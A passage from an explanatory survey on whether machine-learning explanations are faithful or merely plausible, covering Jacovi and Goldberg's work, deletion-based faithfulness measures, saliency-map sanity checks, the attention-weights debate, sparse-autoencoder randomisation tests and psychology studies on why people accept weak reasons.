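where *C* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose a researcher adds this term to the squared difference between the explanation's prediction and the classifier's output, and looks for the prediction that makes the total as small as possible. For a film with a scanner mark and a clear lung, the classifier returns 0.881, but a doctor might expect 0.10. If *C* is 0, the best explanation predicts 0.881, in agreement with the classifier. If *C* is 1, it predicts about 0.49, halfway between the classifier and the doctor. The more doctors trust their own judgement, the less the explanation tells them about the classifier.

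### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Many later papers take their terms from it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, which can write fluent and persuasive explanations that leave out the computations behind their answers.

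As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems like the game commentator in Lipton's paper, where a separate component trained on people's explanations writes a justification for the model's decision. If the hospital trained such a component on radiologists' reports, it would probably write about opacities, as radiologists do, and not about the scanner marks that the classifier depends on.

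Readers can't tell whether an explanation is accurate by judging how good it seems. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so their opinion of the explanation measures only its plausibility. To test accuracy, researchers have to compare the explanation with the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat accuracy as a matter of degree. Like Rudin, they hold that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, so a determined critic can nearly always find a counterexample. "Because of the scanner mark" leaves out the four percentage points that the opacity added, but it is still much more accurate than "because of the opacity". They suggest asking whether a method is accurate enough for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without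 Explaining* (2026) adopts the view that accuracy comes in degrees.

Whether an explanation is accurate also depends on what it has to match. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes *behavioural faithfulness*, where the explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where it also follows the model's internal steps. A printed list of the X-ray classifier's four probabilities would have behavioural faithfulness because it reproduces every output, but it would not show that the classifier adds up two weighted inputs. Rudin made a similar complaint about rules that reproduce COMPAS scores without showing how COMPAS calculates them.

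### What readers take an explanation to mean

Later in 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg concluded in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that the requirement of faithfulness was itself vague and incomplete. They examined text classifiers in which a *selector* picks out some words and a *predictor* classifies the text from those words alone. Other researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received nothing else.

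Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran. The reviewer found the film interesting and was "disappointed" only that it was so short. Suppose "Iran" is more strongly correlated with negative reviews in the training data than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases such as "not disappointed". The developers have trained the selector to choose words that people would choose, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector therefore infers a negative label from "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which returns "negative". If the film had been about Hawaii, the result would have been "positive".

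The predictor used only the word "disappointed", but a reader will wrongly assume that this word is why the whole system called the review negative.

The selector could also pass on its decision through the position of the words, for example by choosing words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a *Trojan explanation*. To test whether it was realistic, they trained another network to predict a classifier's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. With one type of selector, the predictions were right for 69% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 50% by chance, but on a different task they were no better than chance. These results show that the two-part design doesn't rule out Trojan explanations, although Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that they don't prove that any predictor relied on the positions.

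Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to how people explain behaviour. People attribute behaviour to causes (*causal attribution*), but also to beliefs and goals (*social attribution*). Someone who notices that a translation program keeps using the masculine form of "doctor" may conclude the program believes all doctors are men. Similarly, a reader who sees highlighted words may assume the model summarised the text before reaching a decision, or that it decided first and then picked out evidence. An explanation has *aligned faithfulness* if it reports the causes correctly and the model works the way readers will assume.

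The proposed solution changes the order of the steps. The model first classifies the full text, the selector then looks for words that support the result, and the program checks that the model gives the same answer for those words alone. Readers can safely conclude that the highlighted words support the answer, but other words may also have mattered.

This might suggest that accuracy depends on the reader after all. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a way to sort this out. They argue that nobody can judge an explanation's accuracy without a definite claim about the model, and that a list of important features doesn't settle which claim that is. "Because of the opacity" could mean at least three things:

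- The opacity raised the estimate. This is true, since the estimate would otherwise have been 0.881 instead of 0.924.
- The estimate would have been low without the opacity. This is false.
- The opacity would have been enough for a high estimate without the mark. This is false too, because the estimate would have been 0.182.

An explanation's reader and purpose help determine which claim is at issue. Once that is clear, whether the claim is true depends only on the model.

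The law sometimes partly determines whether an explanation is valid. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone a loan must state its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues cite the official interpretation of this rule, which requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rule also allows different ways of choosing the reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

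### Other words for believability

"Believability" is not a standard technical term. The closest equivalents are *plausibility* and *persuasiveness*, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats as synonyms. It defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct or reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found that other authors had used several names for accuracy, including fidelity, accountability, trustworthiness and descriptive accuracy.

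*Justifiability* and *credibility* are related to believability but also depend on the user's background knowledge. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) defines one model as more justifiable than another if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. A rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered days is easy to understand but not justifiable. The paper groups credibility and trustworthiness with justifiability because people judge all three by comparing a model with what they know about the subject. It defines one model as more *plausible* than another if a user is more likely to accept it, and calls this "inherently subjective".

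A rule can be justifiable without being very plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss rules that a program found for predicting which cities have a high quality of life. One rule predicts a high quality of life if many events take place in the city. Another predicts it if musicians have made at least one record there and the city has at least 22 companies or organisations. Both rules are compatible with what people know about cities, but users rated the rule about events much more highly. Fürnkranz and colleagues think that a rule has to be justifiable before it can be plausible. But prior knowledge may be wrong, so a rule that is both justifiable and plausible to one user can still be invalid.

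In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration use "plausibility" in a different sense, to mean agreement with expert annotations or some other ground truth. They compare the region a heat map highlights with the known location of a lesion, dividing the area of overlap by the area that either covers. Under this definition, a heat map can be highly plausible even if no doctor finds it convincing.

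Lago and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the X-ray classifier. If a model separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of a scan, a heat map of that background has low plausibility but can have high fidelity, their word for accuracy. They say developers should evaluate the two properties independently, but they also recommend checking plausibility before fidelity, and asking doctors to assess a method only after it has passed both checks. If the model is faulty, this procedure could eliminate the explanation that would have revealed the fault.

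### Why a believable but inaccurate explanation may be the worst case

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" here, because the explanation's accuracy has legal consequences.

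An inaccurate explanation can do more harm when it is convincing. Suppose a model gives a defendant a high risk score mainly because of his postcode, but the explanation cites his four earlier convictions. The judge considers convictions a proper reason and relies on the score. The defence lawyer would have objected to the postcode, but doesn't know about it and argues about the convictions instead. An accurate explanation would have revealed the role of the postcode to both of them, and even an inaccurate one, if unconvincing, would have given the judge a reason to question the score.

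The X-ray classifier could mislead a doctor in the same way. If she accepts the explanation "because of the opacity", she will expect the classifier to respond to opacities in other patients. But it gives a probability of only 0.182 to a patient with an opacity and no scanner mark, and 0.881 to one with a clear lung and a scanner mark.

In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. A system built to be persuasive will produce persuasive justifications for the model's mistakes. They liken the "Iran" explanation to a lie and an honest error to an innocent mistake, and conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. The comparison doesn't require the model to intend to deceive, since the selector's training is enough to produce the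 misleading highlight.

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, share the concern about deception but give believability a larger role. They distinguish the *evidence*, such as the numbers a program extracts from a model, from the *interpretation*, which is what people take that evidence to mean. They think the interpretation should be accurate first of all, but that the final presentation also has to make sense to the people who will use it. This is reasonable, because an accurate explanation does little good if everyone dismisses it. For example, a doctor who took "because of the scanner mark" for a software glitch might keep using the classifier.

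A believable but inaccurate explanation doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights never showed what the model relied on. Such a system might help someone answer trivia questions, but it would not help a judge who needed to know whether a defendant's score depended on his convictions or his postcode.

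## How can one test whether an explanation is accurate about the model?

Researchers test whether an explanation is accurate by changing the input or the model and checking the effect. They might delete the inputs that the explanation cites and see how much the model's output changes, or replace the model's parameters with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes. These tests can expose an inaccurate explanation, but passing them doesn't prove it accurate, because every test depends on assumptions that can fail.

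### Why human approval can't be the test

People who need an explanation can't judge its accuracy, because they don't understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg add that, for the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations to compare new ones with.

They also reject testing an explanation by comparing it with the evidence experts would cite. People need explanations of a model's mistakes as well as its successes, but experts can only point out what the model should have used.

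Researchers can't test an explanation's accuracy by measuring whether it improves people's decisions either. Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system, which highlights random words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong, would pass such a test. If the model answers 80 of 100 trivia questions correctly, a user who always follows it scores 80. A user who sees the highlights can answer the other 20 questions herself, and if she gets half of them right, she scores 90. A researcher who looked only at her score would conclude that the explanations were good, even though the highlighted words and punctuation were chosen at random. Any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' decisions.

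In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) add that people's satisfaction isn't a good substitute. They cite a finding that satisfaction with explanations depended largely on how long people took to respond and had no clear relation to accuracy.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests researchers were using and found three assumptions behind them. They don't necessarily endorse any of these assumptions, and each has counterexamples.

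One test relies on the *model assumption*, which does not always hold, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be inaccurate. But suppose that every portable X-ray at a hospital has both a scanner mark and inverted colours, and no other film has either. A classifier that looks for the mark will agree with one that looks for inverted colours on every film the hospital owns, even though the accurate explanations of their outputs are different.

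Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation therefore shouldn't change much when the input barely changes and the output stays the same. Some researchers test for this stability by adding a constant to the input values. Rudin's rule list for Broward County is a counterexample to the assumption. It predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with two prior offences because he is a man aged 18 to 20. It predicts the same for a 21-year-old man with two prior offences, but under the next rule, which depends on his record. The two inputs are nearly identical and the predictions are the same, but accurate explanations of them must differ. The assumption is also hard to apply to text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount.

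Feature attributions depend on the *linearity assumption*, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Shanklin and colleagues describe a credit model that adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a researcher who changes one factor at a time will conclude that neither matters. Even the X-ray classifier breaks the assumption slightly. An opacity adds 6.3 percentage points to the probability of pneumonia on a film without a scanner mark, but only 4.3 points on a film with one.

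### How often does a stand-in agree with the model?

If the explanation is itself a model, such as a short decision tree, researchers can measure its *fidelity*, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the original:

fidelity = (number of cases where *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / (number of cases tested)

Here *f* is the original model and *g* is the stand-in. Fidelity depends heavily on which cases the researchers test. Suppose a hospital has 100 films. Sixty have neither a mark nor an opacity, 30 have both, five have only an opacity and five have only a mark. The X-ray classifier gives a probability above 50% when there is a mark and below 50% when there isn't. A stand-in with the single rule "pneumonia if there is an opacity" agrees with it on 90 films, so its fidelity is 90%, although it uses the wrong feature. On the ten films with only one of the two features, its fidelity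 is 0%.

Yang and colleagues report that researchers often compare the accuracy of the stand-in and the original model. This is a weaker check than measuring how often the two agree, because two models that are each right in 90% of cases can still disagree in up to 20%.

A heat map makes no predictions, so it has no fidelity in this sense. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a test in which people see the input and the explanation and guess what the model returned. But their guesses also depend on what they already know. A doctor who sees a heat map that highlights an opacity can guess "pneumonia" from her medical training even if the classifier never used the opacity.

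### Deleting what the explanation cites

The most common tests for feature attributions delete part of the input. Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced two such measures in 2020. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability the model assigned to its original prediction, and let *R* be the set of features the explanation cites.

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency gap = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

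An accurate explanation cites features the model relied on, so the probability should fall a lot when those features are removed (high comprehensiveness) and hardly at all when only those features are kept (a small sufficiency gap).

The classifier returns 0.924 for the X-ray film with both a scanner mark and an opacity. Deleting a feature means switching it from 1 to 0.

| Feature cited | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only it | Sufficiency gap |
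|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | 0.881 | 0.043 | 0.182 | 0.742 |
| Scanner mark | 0.182 | 0.742 | 0.881 | 0.043 |

The scanner mark is the better explanation on both measures, and neither measure uses a doctor's opinion. The two measures have to agree here because the classifier has only two features, so deleting one is the same as keeping only the other.

Longer explanations have an unfair advantage on these measures. Citing both features gives the best possible scores, a comprehensiveness of 0.805 and a sufficiency gap of zero, but the doctor still can't tell which one mattered. Researchers therefore need to compare explanations of the same length.

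### Inputs that no patient would produce

Deletion is simple for the invented classifier because its features are yes-or-no facts, and films with all four combinations of them could exist. A real network receives pixels, so to remove an opacity, a researcher has to replace it with something else, perhaps a black rectangle. No patient's lung contains a black rectangle, and the network never saw one in training. If the probability falls, the network may have relied on the opacity, or it may just be reacting to the rectangle.

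Text has the same problem. To measure the sufficiency gap, a researcher might cut a film review down to the words "disappointed short", which is unlike any review the model was trained on. Shanklin and colleagues cite several papers showing that such unfamiliar inputs can distort the results.

Sara Hooker and colleagues responded in 2019 with a test called ROAR, which removes the supposedly important features and then retrains the model. Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar, but it also changes the model's parameters, so the retrained model may use features that the original ignored. For example, if the X-ray classifier were retrained on films without marks, it might depend much more on opacities. ROAR therefore gives less direct evidence about the original model.

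### Do saliency maps change when the network is scrambled?

Researchers can avoid altering inputs by changing the model instead. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a network's parameters contain what it has learned. If an explanation method produces the same map after the parameters are replaced with random numbers, the map can't be showing what the network learned.

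Their largest experiment used Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in the ImageNet collection of photographs. They randomised it in 17 stages, from the layers nearest the output back towards the image. At each stage they drew new saliency maps and compared them with the originals, using several measures of similarity. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, and also randomised one layer at a time.

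The results differed between methods:

- Maps of the plain *gradient* changed, as they should. So did those from *GradCAM*, which works from the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that scans for visual patterns).
- *Guided backpropagation* works backwards through the network like the gradient, but discards negative values on the way. Its maps didn't change however much of the network the researchers randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies these maps by GradCAM's, failed too.
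- *Integrated gradients* adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, lost their correlation with the original almost immediately.

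In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. They trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the false labels, and on new images the networks did no better than chance. Guided backpropagation still produced a map that marked most of the digit as relevant, and someone could easily have accepted it as an explanation of a working classifier.

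The researchers compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector doesn't use the network, but its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. This is partly because several methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the image's shapes remain visible even if the gradient is random. A viewer who sees the bird's outline in the map assumes that the network used it to recognise the bird.

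Later papers found that a method's result can depend on how the test is set up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to randomised parameters, but that results depended on how the random numbers were chosen. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that results also depend on the task. If a photograph contains one large object, an accurate map and a map of the edges may both highlight that object. The paper therefore used images containing several objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. On tasks like these, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

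Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of a new image classifier in turn, found that its maps changed, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test doesn't establish that, because useless explanations can also pass it. If a program used the network's parameters to seed a random-number generator and drew the resulting noise, its maps would pass because they would change whenever the parameters did. Adebayo and colleagues recommended the tests only for ruling methods out.

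### The dispute over attention weights

A similar dispute arose over attention weights. The models were text classifiers that read a passage word by word, produced a list of numbers for each position, and combined these lists in a weighted average. Many researchers had treated a large weight as a sign that the word at that position was important.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) concluded that standard attention weights do not explain predictions. They compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients, and found that the two were often uncorrelated. They also changed the weights in trained models, by shuffling them and by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals, and often found weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. For example, a film-review classifier might return "positive" with most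 of its attention on "brilliant", and return the same answer with the attention moved to an uninformative word.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's evidence on correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parameters and chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding another set of weights doesn't make the original set wrong.

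They then checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions that gave every position the same weight. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. For sorting news articles into world and business news, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The weights could hardly matter there, so altering them proved little. For identifying patients with diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

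In a further experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours, and they set the weight it gave each word. If the original model's attention weights were arbitrary, they should be no more useful to this network than any others. The researchers also tested weights from complete models they had trained to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention.

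| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences (sentiment) | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitation model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the original weights were better than the ones the simple network learned for itself, and they were clearly better than the imitation's on every task except anaemia. This shows that the original weights aren't arbitrary and that they pick out words useful for the task. But a person's highlights might well do the same, and the experiment doesn't show that the original model's predictions depended on those words.

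Madsen and colleagues identify a more basic problem, which is that the numbers at each position already contain information from other words by the time such a model applies its attention weights. A large weight at the position of "film" may reflect the word "brilliant" just before it. The weights can therefore show accurately how the model combined the positions and still mislead a reader who assumes that each weight applies only to the word at its position.

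Serrano and Smith went back to deletion, removing words in order of supposed importance to see how soon the classifier changed its decision. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), they found that attention weights combined with their gradients ranked words better than attention weights alone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the dispute had relied mainly on experiments, and cites work suggesting that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. The dispute also concerned an older kind of network with a single attention layer, so its results don't carry over directly to current language models, which have many.

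### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

More recently, researchers have applied randomisation tests to a popular tool for studying the insides of language models. Single neurons usually respond to a jumble of concepts, so researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to break a layer's activity into simpler components. It approximates the activity *x* as

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

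where each *d* is a direction that the autoencoder has learned and each *z* measures how strongly that component is active. There may be tens of thousands of components, but training pushes nearly all the *z* values to zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each component corresponds to a concept that the language model uses.

Models have too many components for people to examine by hand. Researchers often show another language model passages that strongly activate a component and ask it for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A language model then uses the description to predict where else the component will be active. Researchers count the component as interpretable if the predictions are right.

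Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores required a trained model. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random parameters. For the largest model, the descriptions scored about equally well whether its parameters were trained or random. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that the same word was represented differently each time it appeared, and the scores dropped almost to chance. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, in line with earlier work on very small networks.

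In randomised models, components tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, or to just a few. In trained models, components in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. So a description such as "the word *bank*" may be accurate about a component that shows nothing the language model learned in training. Heap and colleagues allow that the autoencoders may faithfully capture the little that a random network does. They recommend routinely comparing results with random models, and measuring how abstract the components are.

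Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They started with artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Each data point was a mixture of about 20 of these directions. Four types of autoencoder all reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally count as a good result, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions and the best found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common.

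They then trained autoencoders on a layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, holding some parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. A version that could adjust its directions only slightly did nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder at reproducing the layer's activity (0.79 against 0.85) and at producing components that a language model could describe (0.88 against 0.90). It did as well as the fully trained one on a causal test, in which researchers alter components so that the model outputs, for instance, that Paris is in Japan, without changing its output about the language Parisians speak.

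"Slightly" understates the change, since each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its starting point. Versions with fixed random parts did worse on two of these tests. They reproduced only 58–60% of the variation, and scored around 0.6 on the causal test, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training. The standard measures therefore detect some of what training adds. The gap was smallest when researchers used a single component to recognise a concept, such as the topic of a news story. On that test, an autoencoder with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of components, a few will match any concept by chance.

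They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They say the same procedure could also be applied to related tools such as transcoders, but they haven't tried it.

### Why accuracy measures disagree

Even without randomness or unfamiliar inputs, two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues compared eight measures and divided them into three groups. Some check whether the cited features matter when someone removes or alters them, as comprehensiveness does. Others check whether the cited features are enough, or whether the remaining ones are irrelevant, as the sufficiency gap does. The third group checks whether the numbers in a feature attribution predict how the output will change. One measure of this kind is *infidelity*:

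infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The average is taken over many small alterations to the input, and the predicted change is the sum of the altered features' attributions. For the film with both features, the Shapley values are 0.752 for the scanner mark and 0.053 for the opacity. Deleting the mark lowers the probability by 0.742 and deleting the opacity lowers it by 0.043, so each predicted change is about 0.01 too large.

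Shanklin and colleagues' example of a refused loan shows how much the measures can differ. The lender's model calculates the log-odds that an applicant will default. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 if they occur together, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, regardless of what else is in the file. The applicant has all four problems, which together add 9.5. If the lender gives only one reason, the measures (calculated here in log-odds) are as follows.

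| Reason given | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |

The short credit history has better comprehensiveness, because removing it eliminates the whole joint effect. Missed payments have the better sufficiency gap, because a short history has no effect on its own. Shapley values split the joint effect equally between the two factors, so a lender that chose two reasons by Shapley value would name missed payments and enquiries. But if the lender's record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the letter. The applicant would not know to check that record, because the letter would not mention it.

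The results also depend on what replaces a deleted feature. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing a refused applicant with an approved one, and their example used an approved applicant with a very favourable profile. Shanklin and colleagues think the comparison should be with someone who was only just approved, because the refused applicant wants to know where she fell short of the standard. The main reasons she missed that standard may differ from the main reasons she falls short of an ideal customer.

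They conclude that most of these disagreements aren't measurement errors. Comprehensiveness tests whether the score depended on the short credit history, and the sufficiency gap tests whether the short history was enough to produce it, so researchers have to decide which claim they are testing before they choose a measure. This is persuasive for the loan, where every number is known and the measures still conflict. In experiments on real networks, unfamiliar inputs could also cause some of the disagreement. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* likewise holds that no single measure is enough for all tasks.

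### What an attribution can't settle

Some feature-attribution methods cannot reliably answer certain questions about a model, whichever measure researchers use. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods whose contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and whose attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their separate attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. If the models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, a user relying on these methods may do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, such as working out how the output would respond to a change in one feature.

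For example, suppose two models estimate a patient's risk from body temperature alone. Both return 10% at the baseline of 37°C and 40% for a patient at 39°C. The contributions have to add up to the difference between these estimates, so temperature gets 30 percentage points in both cases. But at 39.5°C, the first model's estimate rises to 50%, while the second's falls to 30%. Because the attribution is the same for both models, a doctor can't tell from it whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the estimate.

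Attributions answer this question correctly when the model is a simple weighted sum, so the theorems don't show that attributions always fail. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, the doctor could enter 39.5°C and read the model's output.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

If one counterexample makes a method inaccurate, then almost every method is inaccurate and the label is useless for choosing between them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how accurate a method is for particular tasks or groups of inputs, but they left the exact measures for others to develop.

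A single average is not enough to judge an explanation, and it is more useful to state what the explanation claims and which films it applies to. The rule "pneumonia if there is an opacity" matched the X-ray classifier on 90 of the hospital's 100 films, but the other ten were the only ones where a doctor could have discovered that the rule was wrong. On the 35 films with a scanner mark, deleting the mark always lowers the predicted probability of pneumonia by 0.74 to 0.76, so "because of the scanner mark" is a very accurate explanation of those high scores. On the 65 films without a mark, only the opacity affects the score, so the scanner mark cannot explain why one patient scores higher than another.

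## Why do people believe inaccurate explanations?

People can rarely compare an explanation with the model it describes, so they compare it with how they would have reasoned themselves. They tend to believe it if it matches, whatever the model did. Psychologists have also found that people sometimes accept reasons with no content, overrate their own understanding and prefer explanations that include irrelevant science. Some of these findings have held up much better than others.

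### Readers check an explanation against their own reasoning

The doctor who accepts the inaccurate explanation "because of the opacity" can't look inside the X-ray classifier. She can only compare the explanation with how she reads X-rays herself, and she would have looked for an opacity too.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, one ordinary use of highlighted words is to help people decide how much to trust a text classifier. A person who doesn't know the right answer may trust the classifier more if the highlights fall on the words he thinks should matter, and less if they fall on punctuation.

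People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable, even if they have everything they need to check it. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed logically from two premises. Participants accepted 71% of the invalid arguments that had a believable conclusion, but 10% of those with an unbelievable one.

Expectations also affect what people think of the model. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues had people use an image classifier that came with explanations of its individual decisions. When the explanations made little sense to a human, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of how often they had seen it succeed.

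It isn't always a mistake to rely on prior knowledge. Suppose a doctor knows that 70% of pneumonia classifiers rely mainly on opacities. One explanation method names the opacity for 95% of the classifiers that rely on it and for 10% of those that don't. If this method says "because of the opacity", the probability that the classifier relies on opacities rises to

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10) = 96%

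A second method, trained to give explanations that doctors like, names the opacity for 90% of the classifiers that don't rely on it. The same calculation now gives a 71% probability that the classifier relies on the opacity, so the doctor has learned almost nothing from the explanation. Both methods give her the same words, which seem equally convincing in each case.

### Reasons with no content

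In the best-known experiment on empty reasons, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more.

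| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 agreed (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script when little is at stake, and comply if a request has the form of a favour plus a reason. When the favour is larger, they consider the reason's content.

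The evidence for this is thin. The whole effect of the empty reason is a difference of five people between groups of 15, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, Gelman (2024) calculates that the difference for small favours is only just over two standard errors. With both sizes of favour combined, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, and the standard error of that difference is about 11 percentage points. He also criticises writers who cite the experiment as proof that any reason works as well as a good one, since the empty reason had no effect on large favours.

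Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, ran three more experiments at copiers, with 82, 42 and 96 people. The two that also used Langer's requests did not reproduce her result, but Folkes changed some of the wording, so this was only a partial replication. People agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. In any case, letting a stranger use a copier doesn't require anyone to believe anything.

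In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust in software. They gave 30 people a phone app that recommended meals and asked them to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the algorithm used those details to calculate calories, body mass index and nutritional values, and saw the algorithm's level of certainty for each recommendation.

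| Participants out of 10 who… | No explanation | Empty explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
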